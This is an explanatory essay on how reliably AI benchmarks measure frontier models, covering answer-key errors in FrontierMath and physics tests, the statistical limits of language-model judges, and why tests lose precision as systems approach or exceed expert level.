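FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the test's page on the site of the research organization Epoch AI, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Within a month, the estimated error rate in the answer key rose to a final figure of 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the new version released that June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

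If all of those errors changed the right answer, a flawless system would have scored about 58% on the old version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that on the new version Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. All the scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed similar. Like the physician's marks, the old version was a much better guide to the models' ranking than to their ability.

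### An expert audit of six physics tests

Published scores suggested that leading systems still struggled with advanced physics, but physicists who used them in their work often had a better impression. To investigate this mismatch, a Yale-led team of physicists and computer scientists audited six tests whose questions each have a definite final answer (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and examinations. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory; CritPt, on research-level physics; and HLE-Physics, the physics part of the broad academic test Humanity's Last Exam.

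The team first scored several systems with the original materials. On five of the tests, it averaged scores over four attempts per question, and for CritPt it used published scores averaged over five. It then looked for the source of the failures. In a separate run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each question in HLE-Physics and the three tests from public sources one to five times, depending on the test. Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 questions on which every attempt failed. Experts also reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, whether or not the model had failed them.

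The reviewers classified each failure as a model error, a grader error or a benchmark error. In the first two, the question and reference answer are sound. A model error is a wrong response, and a grader error is a right response that the grading software or model rejects. In a benchmark error, the question or its reference answer is defective, for instance because the question is ambiguous or lacks a necessary assumption. One PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving enough information to calculate it. An HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but its key gives minus the square root of 2 because the written solution has an arithmetic error in its last line.

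On the three tests from public sources, the reviewers attributed 91 of the 152 failures to graders, 57 to the questions or reference answers, and only four to the model. On HLE-Physics, they attributed 86 of 98 failures to the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. The team then repaired or removed the defective questions and reran the systems with a common grading method. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics, from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt.

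Ansari and colleagues point to other audits with similar results. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%, although the question set and judge were different.

Results differed on tests that combine images and text. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 23,250 items from 18 such tests. All 12 failed 695 of the items, and human checkers confirmed defects in only 27.8% of those. An item that every model fails may therefore be hard rather than defective. Most of the failures were genuine, which makes sense if the models are weaker at these tasks, because key errors then account for a smaller share of their mistakes.

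### Grading software that rejects right answers

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use fixed rules to compare a response with the reference answer. Reviewers examined some of the failures on each and found that most were grader errors (40 of 56 on PHYBench and 48 of 74 on PRISM-Physics). One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. But the software measures how much editing it takes to turn one expression into the other, and it gave the response zero.

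An item on which the software would reject a right answer counts, in the bound, as an item with a wrong key. Systems write their answers in different forms, so which items these are can depend on the system, and the errors may not cancel in a comparison. On PHYBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues removed the defective questions and had a language model compare the answers instead, the scores were 89.9% and 90.2%.

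Grading may also explain most of the change on CritPt. Before anyone repaired a question, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges under the team's procedure, compared with the published 32.3% on all 70. The 14 unreviewed challenges can't explain that gap, since failing all of them would still have left the model at 66%. The team attributes most of the gap to differences in evaluation. But it had no access to the official reference answers, so its reviewers derived their own, sometimes with help from AI tools. The gap could reflect differences between the two keys as well as faulty grading, and a key derived with a model's help may repeat the model's mistakes.

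### How reviewing only failures affects the score

Counting right answers shows where the higher scores came from. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average number of right answers per attempt at each test, calculated from Ansari and colleagues' results.

| Test | Questions, before and after | Right answers, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 78.5 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
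| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 70.0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 75.5 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 95.5 → 91.3 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 30.5 → 42.8 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 22.6 → 47.3 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, the model had slightly fewer right answers after the correction. Its score rose only because the team dropped questions. On the other four tests, the number of right answers rose because the team changed the grading, repaired questions or both.

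Dropping defective questions is reasonable. It makes the same correction as the formula s/(1 − e), with the advantage that the reviewers know which questions are defective. But on four of the six tests, they looked for defects only among questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Discarding a failed question can only raise the score, even if the question is sound. Suppose a test has 100 sound questions and a model fails 50 of them. If reviewers mistakenly discard ten of those failures as defective, the model's score rises from 50% to about 56%.

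The same procedure keeps any defective question on which the model earned credit. Results for CMT-Benchmark suggest there may be many. Experts found defects in 30 of its 50 questions, leaving 20 sound ones, but the model averaged 30.5 accepted answers before the correction. On average, then, at least ten accepted answers per attempt were to defective questions. Some may still have been right, since a good physicist can often guess which convention a question intends. On HLE-Physics, nobody reviewed the 104 questions that the model had passed, and each wrongly credited answer among the 116 remaining questions would overstate the model's accuracy by 0.9 points.

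Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after the exclusions cover different questions, but they say the model often solved the excluded questions correctly and lost credit only because the reference answer was wrong. That is a good answer to the charge that they simply removed questions the model couldn't solve, but it doesn't address the questions they left unreviewed.

Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures, each with an AI-generated preliminary review, and chose different categories for 56 (29%). A third review settled each disagreement. Most were about whether the grader or the benchmark was at fault, and only 22 were about whether the model was. Nine of those 22 involved tests from public sources. Even if the model was at fault in all nine, at least 139 of the 152 failures would still not be model errors, provided the reviewers were right about the rest.

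The figure for HLE-Physics is less certain. Reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault on 13 questions. If it was, and those questions had stayed in the test, its score could be as low as about 71%. Sampling error in the remaining 116 questions could shift the score by up to 7.5 points either way. The audit gives strong evidence that 47.3% was far too low, but it can't determine the model's true accuracy to within a few points.

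### Expert agreement as a ceiling

A cheaper way to estimate the key error rate is to measure how often experts agree with the key. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts answered questions that others in their field had written. On the full, unfiltered set, they gave the writer's answer 65% of the time. A disagreement can mean that the question is flawed or that the expert made a mistake. In a quarter of the disagreements, the experts' own comments showed that they had made a mistake. Counting those questions as sound raises the agreement rate to 74%.

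A member of that team proposed treating the 74% as a ceiling. Scores below it would remain valid, assuming systems learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match a mistaken key. Testers would stop treating gains above it as evidence of better science. The figure is cautious, since some of the remaining disagreements may also be experts' mistakes that nobody noticed.

The 74% applies to the full set, not to GPQA Diamond, the subset most developers report. The team chose Diamond questions that both experts had answered correctly, or that one had answered correctly and the other had missed through a clear mistake. Some flawed questions may remain, since two people can reach the same answer for the wrong reasons, but the share of sound questions should be well above 74%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page, gives expert accuracy on Diamond as 65%, but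 that figure is also for the full set. Experts did much better on the Diamond questions because of how they were chosen, so a system that scores above 65% on Diamond has not necessarily beaten the experts.

Later scores are consistent with a much higher ceiling for Diamond. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. If flawed questions never earn credit, at most 3.7% of them, or about seven questions, can be flawed. If 26% were flawed, the system would have had to match the key on about 44 of 51 flawed questions, which is hardly possible by luck.

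Leaked answers or predictable errors could produce such a result, though. One GPQA question on quantum computing misuses a technical term and gets a coefficient wrong, but a physicist who noticed the mistakes could still tell which answer the writer intended. According to the proposal, a system that scores above the ceiling may have become better at anticipating question writers' mistakes, which is a skill but not the one the test is meant to measure.

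The scores also can't show whether the last seven or so failures are the system's errors or the key's, so GPQA Diamond can't distinguish a system that is right 97% of the time from a perfect one. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a separate set of runs with a top score of 95.45%, no longer includes new models because the test is saturated, with the strongest systems too close together to tell apart. Experts could review the few questions the best systems still miss, but they would also have to check some of the others to avoid repeating the physics audit's one-sided selection.

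### Questions on which experts disagree

Experts can disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. One UGPhysics question asks whether a particle on a spring can return to its resting position faster with less friction than critical damping provides. The reference answer is no. GPT-5.6 Sol answered yes, and the reviewer agreed, because critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting, but a particle with less friction can reach the resting position sooner and then overshoot it. If the question's writer meant "without overshooting", the reference answer is right, but the question omits that condition.

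Experts can also agree that a question has a flaw and still disagree about how much it matters. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online discussion, a critic called the first public example problem nonsense as written. The problem's author agreed that one formula made no sense but thought dismissing the whole problem went too far, because models had reportedly found approaches that gave nearly correct answers.

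The same difficulty arises in grading mathematical proofs, even without a reference answer. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes expert graders who met at Harvard for two days to mark proofs written by AI systems. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper subject to minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

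In such cases, a system's true accuracy depends on which reading or standard the tester adopts. Annotator agreement can help bound accuracy, but it can't determine what an ambiguous question means. A tester can set a standard in advance, as the proof graders did, or calculate the score twice, counting every disputed answer first as wrong and then as right. If experts dispute 5% of a test's questions and a system gets another 93% right, its accuracy is between 93% and 98%, and the test could not certify 99% under either count.

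## Judges less accurate than the system they judge

Many AI tasks have no answer key, so a judge has to decide whether each response is right. Expert judges are slow and expensive, so testers often use a language model instead. A new system may well be better at the task than the person or model marking it. The judge's mistakes can then reverse the ranking of two systems, and a few reliable marks may not be enough to correct the ranking.

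### How the better system can get the lower score

Suppose a judge marks a test of 100 yes/no questions by answering each one itself and giving credit when the system's answer matches. The judge is right on 80 questions. System A is right on those 80 and 5 more, and system B on those 80 and 15 more, so B is better, with 95 right answers to A's 85.

Both systems match the judge on the 80 questions the judge gets right. The judge is wrong on the other 20, so it gives no credit for right answers there. A gets 5 of these right and 15 wrong. Because each question has only two possible answers, A's 15 wrong answers match the judge's, so A gets credit for them and scores 95. B gets 15 of the 20 right and 5 wrong, so it gets credit only for the 5 wrong answers and scores 85.

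| System | Right answers | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the judge | 80 | 100 |
| A | 85 | 95 |
| B | 95 | 85 |
| A flawless system | 100 | 80 |

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that the ranking always reverses in this way when each question has only two possible answers and the systems are right wherever the judge is right. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

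The reversal can persist with more than two possible answers. With four options, A and B could give wrong answers that differ from the judge's. If a third of their wrong answers matched the judge's, A would score 85 and B about 81.7, so B would still come last. If none matched, both would score 80.

The other condition matters more. If B also did better than A on questions the judge gets right, it would gain credit there and might keep its lead. But a system that already knows nearly everything the judge knows can improve only where the judge is wrong, and on a yes/no test each of those improvements lowers its score. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which better classifiers mostly got right whatever worse ones got right. They also had Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, mark the ten best models on that test as of July 2024. The resulting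 ranking was badly scrambled, though not completely reversed.

Dorner and colleagues simulated a much less accurate judge, which gave the right answer 60% of the time and a random wrong answer otherwise. It did better, preserving the ranking almost perfectly, because its mistakes were unrelated to the systems' mistakes and so lowered every score in much the same way. The physician in the opening case was this kind of judge, which is why she could rank two systems that were both more accurate than she was.

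### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers often justify using a model as a judge by citing its agreement rate, the share of its marks that match experts' marks. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses, model judges agreed with experts 85% of the time but did not consistently preserve the ranking of the best models.

If a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time, 15% of its marks are wrong. A system's score is 15 points too high if all the wrong marks are passes, and 15 points too low if they are all failures. A system that is right 60% of the time could therefore score 75%, while one that is right 89% of the time scores 74%. With an agreement rate of r, a judge is certain to rank two systems correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points at 85%. Leading systems often differ by a few points at most, so Dorner and colleagues calculate that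 the judge would have to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time for every system in the comparison.

A judge's 85% agreement rate cannot guarantee a correct ranking of two systems that outperform the judge. If both are right more than 85% of the time, their accuracies differ by less than 15 points, which is smaller than the judge's 15% disagreement rate.

This is a worst case, and a judge usually passes some wrong responses and fails some correct ones. But the agreement rate doesn't show how many errors are of each kind. It also rises with the accuracy of the system, even if the judge has no skill. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that passed 95% of its responses at random would agree with the truth 90.5% of the time. The average score from this judge would be correct, but it would give any other system the same score.

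### Correcting the judge with true labels

A tester can measure a judge's bias by establishing the truth for a small sample of responses. The usual method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). It takes the judge's average mark on a large set of responses and adds the average difference between the truth and the judge's mark on the small set:

estimate = (average judge mark on N responses) + (average of truth minus judge mark on n other responses)

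Suppose the physician from the opening case marks 100,000 answers from a system that is right 99% of the time, and passes 94.1% of them. The buyer also has true labels for another 1,000 answers. Of these 1,000, 990 are right and the physician passes 941. Her pass rate is 4.9 points too low on this sample, so the buyer adds 4.9 points to 94.1% and gets 99.0%.

The correction works regardless of the judge's bias because the buyer measures that bias on the system under test. Developers can adapt the method to more complicated scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to measures of ranked search results and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live product.

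But the 1,000 true labels would have given 99.0% on their own. The judge's marks can only make that estimate more precise, and in this case they make it less precise. The standard error is 0.31 points with the true labels alone and 0.69 points with the correction. The reason is the variance of the corrected estimate, which has two parts:

variance = Var(judge mark)/N + Var(truth − judge mark)/n

The buyer can shrink the first term cheaply by having the physician mark more answers, but shrinking the second requires more true labels. In a sample of 1,000, the system makes about 10 mistakes and the physician about 50, so the size of her bias is harder to estimate than the system's accuracy.

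A refined version of PPI gives the judge's marks less weight when they carry little information. The best weight here is about 0.16. At that weight, the physician's marks on 100,000 answers reduce the standard error from 0.31 to 0.29 points.

How much a judge helps depends on the correlation, ρ, between its marks and the truth. Even with unlimited judge marks, n true labels give at most the precision that n/(1 − ρ²) true labels would give alone. The table applies this formula to the same physician, who is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers.

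| True accuracy of the system | ρ² | What 1,000 true labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.80 | 5,090 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 3,730 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 2,530 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 1,810 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 1,170 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 1,020 |

The judge's accuracy is the same in every row, but as the system improves, a larger share of the answers she fails are right, so a failing mark becomes weaker evidence that an answer is wrong.

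### The factor-of-two limit

In the table, the physician's marks stop doubling the value of the true labels somewhere between 90% and 95%. Dorner and colleagues proved more generally that if a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the system is right, ρ² cannot exceed one half. PPI can then at most double the value of the true labels, however many responses the judge marks. For yes/no marks, they also showed that no other unbiased method can do better from the same random samples.

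Even in the best case, false alarms limit how much such a judge can help. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all 10 wrong answers and its mistakes are all false alarms. It then marks 20 answers as wrong when only 10 are. Combining its marks with true labels gives an estimate of the system's accuracy as precise as one from 1.98 times as many true labels alone. If the judge missed any wrong answers, its marks would help less.

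The limit is much lower when the systems are right wherever the judge is right, as in the ranking reversal. Dorner and colleagues found that on yes/no questions, adding the judge then helps at most as much as collecting 12.5% more true labels. For systems A and B, the gain is only about 1%. A tester can still rank A and B correctly by using true labels, but needs almost as many as without the judge.

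A judge that is more accurate than the system but still makes at least half as many mistakes can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most a factor of four. A tenfold reduction requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the system. The limit depends on accuracy at judging, so it matters less for tasks where checking a response is much easier than producing it.

The limit also applies to judges that give each response a probability of being right instead of a pass or a fail, though these probabilities are often more informative. Dorner and colleagues proved that PPI still gains at most a factor of two if the probabilities, once recalibrated, are no more accurate on average than the system being judged.

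### Experiments with 2024 models

The paper's experiments used models that are now obsolete, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of models. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU and calculated the largest possible gain for each pairing of judge and system. The gain was below a factor of two, often well below, for every system except the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, so the limit held in cases the theorem does not cover.

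On MT-Bench, GPT-4 compared responses from six chatbots, and a majority vote of experts was taken as the truth. The gain approached two for some systems but never reached it. On MMLU, with the judge giving probabilities instead of yes/no marks, the gain slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate. The gain stayed below two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

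A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects, so Dorner and colleagues also calculated the gain for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, both stronger models, the gain was below two in every subject. When GPT-4 was the model being judged, the gain exceeded two in only six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama.

### Attempts to get around the limit

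*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that, for yes/no marks, the weighted version of PPI has the lowest variance any standard method can reach in large samples. To do better, testers have to change an assumption of the proofs, such as the absence of bias or the random choice of responses to label.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces variance by accepting a little bias. It estimates the judge's error rates along with the system's failure rate, but limits those error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled responses. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. A version that treats responses separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared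 with the best alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows that testers can also lower the best achievable variance by making justified assumptions about the judge, such as that expected quality rises with the judge's score. But that assumption can be false when the judge is weaker than the system. In the yes/no example, the judge fails 5 of A's answers, all of which are right, and passes 95, of which 80 are right.

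Choosing which responses to label can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model to choose which test items to label when evaluating a larger model from the same family. On a corrected version of MMLU, 144 labels chosen this way gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random.

These savings don't simply add up. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted responses into ten groups by the judge's score and had people label the same share of each group. This already uses much of the information in the judge's scores. Adding the best correction of the kind they tested reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main comparisons. They also found that a more precise estimate of each system's score did not necessarily help testers pick the best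 system.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger efficiency gains, from 2.73 to 11.03 times. It estimates a model's accuracy separately for each subject or difficulty level, combining judge scores with other auxiliary signals such as the model's own confidence. By the paper's formula, even the smallest gain would require signals that explain at least 63% of the variation in correctness. A judge no more accurate than the system can explain at most half, so the results are consistent with the theorem if the combined signals were more accurate than the models under test. Some of the gain may also come from sharing data between neighboring difficulty levels.

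A cheap judge can save money without reducing the number of true labels. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini, corrected for bias, identified 89% of the top-ranked items for about 1.4 cents, while GPT-5.1 identified 93% for about 28 cents. For expert tasks, however, labels are usually the main expense.

### Reusing a judge's error rates

PPI needs new true labels for every system. A tester could avoid this by measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to later systems. An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, works this way. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails):

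true accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the physician, this is (0.941 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90, or 99%. If her error rates are the same for every system, the buyer could evaluate the next system without new labels, and the factor-of-two limit would not apply. Chen and colleagues show, however, that PPI is more precise when the labels come from the system under test.

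The denominator, Youden's J, measures how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. Dividing by J restores the real gap between two systems, but it magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Dividing by 0.9 barely changes the mistake, while dividing by 0.1 makes it ten times larger.

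*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether error rates carry over from one system to another. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers to the academic test MMLU-Pro from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the judges' values of J.

| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
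| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at spotting Gemma 3's mistakes than Qwen's. When Fiedler used the same judge error rates for both systems, the corrected comparison ranked them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence. In mathematics, the systems' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw marks put them 4.6 points apart in the opposite order.

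Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing error rates between them. This requires true labels for each system, so reusing error rates saves less labeling. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), most evaluations with model judges still report the raw pass rate without a confidence interval.

Statistical models can also estimate a judge's error rates from repeated judgments, without any true labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated a judge that accepted false cases more often than true ones, with a J of −0.30. From the judgments alone, the model could not detect that the judge was wrong more often than right, and it ranked a true case above a false one only 27% of the time. With true labels for 10% of the items, it did so 72% of the time.

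### Mistakes that judges and systems share

A copy of the judge scored 100 in the yes/no example because it made all the same mistakes, so a judge can favor a similar system without recognizing its style. Dorner and colleagues cite studies in which models rated their own outputs above those of other models, and studies in which judges preferred longer responses or lists regardless of quality. If a developer uses one model to judge both that model's successor and a competitor's system, either bias could give the successor an unearned lead.

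Fiedler's figures allow a rough check on whether judges favor models from their own family, though two judges and one pair of systems are too few to settle the question. Gemma 4 was worse at spotting mistakes by Gemma 3, an earlier model in its family, than mistakes by Qwen. But Mistral Large showed a similar gap, so something about Gemma 3's biology answers may have made them hard for any model to judge.

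Recent models are less susceptible to known biases than older ones, but not immune. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) altered test material to trigger 12 biases, including preferences for longer or more assertive responses. Overall susceptibility was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.3% for o4-mini and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Susceptibility to response order still varied widely, at 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 25.4% for Kimi K2 and 45.8% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The 12 biases did not include self-preference.

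A second judge is a weak check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and found a correlation of about 0.39 between their errors. By the same formula that applies to questions in groups, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise that number to 2.6. On the three datasets, the nine were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. The best single judge scored higher than the panel on two datasets and 0.2 points lower on the third.

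Those exact figures may not hold for stronger models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which also measures dependence between judges, drew mostly on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. Its estimates for frontier models are based on few errors, and it cautions against applying its numbers to very different judges or tasks. Testers also need about 100 trusted labels to estimate the dependence, since they can't learn it from the judges' agreement alone.

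Judging more responses doesn't correct shared mistakes. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used model judges to assess responses to questions that had become too easy to separate the strongest systems, then predicted each system's capability from those assessments. In at least two cases, one in mathematics and one in science, the predictions got worse as the judges assessed more items, and they did not recover. If sampling error had been the only problem, the predictions should have improved.

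### People as judges

The factor-of-two limit applies to people as well as models. Dorner and colleagues point out that if a majority vote of crowd workers is less accurate than the system under test, the workers' labels add little to true labels. The physician's row at 99% shows the same for experts.

Without a better judge, testers can't measure an expert's accuracy directly, but they can estimate it from how often two experts agree. If both are right 95% of the time on yes/no questions and their mistakes are independent, they agree 90.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions of equal accuracy and independent mistakes, if they agree 82% of the time, each is right about 90% of the time. Shared training or a misleading question can lead both experts to make the same mistakes, and the calculation then overstates their accuracy.

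In a recent audit of physics tests by Ansari and colleagues, pairs of reviewers examined 196 responses from a frontier system that the tests had marked wrong, and they agreed on 174 of them (89%) about whether the model was at fault. If their mistakes were independent, each reviewer would be about 94% accurate. But the audit ultimately attributed only about 5% of all the failures it reviewed to the model, and agreement is easy when one verdict is so rare. Two reviewers who each blamed the model for a random 6% of failures would also agree 89% of the time. The reviewers surely did better than chance, since they worked through the physics, but their agreement rate can't show it. The AI-generated preliminary reviews could also have led both reviewers to the same mistake.

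Most research on correcting judges doesn't address this problem because it treats human labels as the truth. Liu and colleagues, for example, measure how closely each method recovers the scores people would have given if they had marked every response. Those scores are the right target for a test of human preferences, but they are the right target for a test of whether medical answers are correct only if people mark the answers correctly.

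If the buyer in the opening case used the physician's marks as the true labels and corrected a model judge against them, the estimate would converge on the physician's pass rate of 94.1%, not the system's true accuracy of 99%, however many responses the model marked. A model judge that copied the physician's mistakes would appear unbiased.

Labels used to correct a judge's scores have the same limit as an answer key, so certifying 99% accuracy requires labels with an error rate below 1%, or an independent way to measure their error rate. A panel of experts could provide labels that accurate if its members' mistakes were independent enough.

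## Why tests lose precision above human level

Even with perfectly accurate labels, a test loses precision when its items are too easy for the system. Harder items would restore precision, but people have to write them, solve them and check the answers, and few people can do that at the level of the strongest systems.

### How much information an item gives

Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, explains a test result by the ability of the person or system and the difficulty of each item. In the simplest model, both are numbers on one scale, and the probability of a right answer is

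P = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A system has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. A system one unit above an item solves it 73% of the time, and one 4.6 units above solves it 99% of the time.

If all n items on a test are equally difficult, a test-taker has the same probability P of answering each one correctly. The expected number of right answers rises by about nP(1 − P) per unit of ability, and chance makes the number vary with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 − P)). Dividing the standard deviation by the rate of increase gives the standard error of the estimated ability, 1/√(nP(1 − P)). When items differ in difficulty, each has its own P, and the sum of P(1 − P) over all items is called the test information. The standard error is then one over the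 square root of the test information.

When a system solves each of 100 items half the time, the test information is 25 and the standard error is 0.2 units of ability. If it solves them 99% of the time, the information falls to 0.99 and the standard error rises to about 1.0.

| Chance of solving each item | Standard error with 100 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
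| 75% | 0.23 | 130 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 280 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 530 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 3.2 | 25,000 |

When scores are near 100%, a system that makes half as many errors as another is about 0.7 units higher in ability. A test with a standard error of 1.0 unit is too coarse to detect that difference.

An item that a system solves 1% of the time gives as little information about its ability as one it solves 99% of the time, so a test is most precise for systems near the level its designers aimed at. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied item response theory to tests of language models and found that even the hardest items were well below the ability of the best models of the time.

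### Who can write the items

A system with the general knowledge of an average adult is easy to test because almost anyone can write the questions. Other people can answer them, which exposes mistakes in the answer key and provides a human score for comparison. For a system that works at the level of a specialist, both jobs need specialists.

The number of people who can write and check test items falls quickly as the required ability rises. Suppose a field has 100,000 practitioners whose ability follows a normal distribution. About 2,300 are at least two standard deviations above average, 135 are at least three above, and only three are at least four above. Those three could write some items and check one another's answers, but a human baseline at their level would be an average over three people. Above the level of the best practitioner, nobody can confirm an answer by solving the problem,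 and there is no human score for comparison. Testers can then use only problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) similarly argues that an item that separates the leading systems must be too hard for them to solve reliably, have a well-defined answer, and take people only reasonable effort to write. Research mathematicians reportedly spent months writing the few hundred problems in FrontierMath. Making problems longer or more complicated is easier, but it often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty. Hard questions can also be faulty, so, as *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) points out, a task that every system fails is informative only once testers know why.

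### Whether hard items are becoming too expensive

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build an economic model of this scarcity. In their model, an item's value peaks when its difficulty equals the capability of the leading systems, much as P(1 − P) peaks at 50%, and falls if the item leaks into training data. They assume that the cost of writing an item rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, so keeping a test informative costs more and more as systems improve. They add that whoever pays for a test receives only part of its benefit to society, so private companies will spend too little on it.

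The assumption about cost is the weak point. Esposito and Zhang support it with pay data on more than 1,000 legal, medical, engineering and financial professionals who do AI training and evaluation tasks through micro1. These workers earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This is decent evidence that harder work pays more, but it doesn't show that the cost accelerates. Pay for a mixture of training and evaluation tasks is also only indirect evidence about the cost of writing test items, and the data come from a company whose business is supplying such experts.

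A premium of that size is small compared with the gain in information. One item that a system solves half the time provides as much information as 25 items that it solves 99% of the time, so a tester should be willing to pay up to 25 times as much for it. As long as suitable experts exist, their pay is unlikely to stop a well-funded developer from building a better test. The model is less useful once systems surpass the best experts, because it assumes that better evaluators can always produce harder items, and by then there are none to hire.

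### When experts' answers are the standard

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim argues that testers may not notice when a system becomes superhuman, by which he means far better than the top humans. He imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track progress in computer chess. The program Mac Hack VI could then win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have graded each program's moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs correctly. By the late 1990s the method would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. A decade later, every chess engine was better than the best humans, and the grades would have been meaningless.

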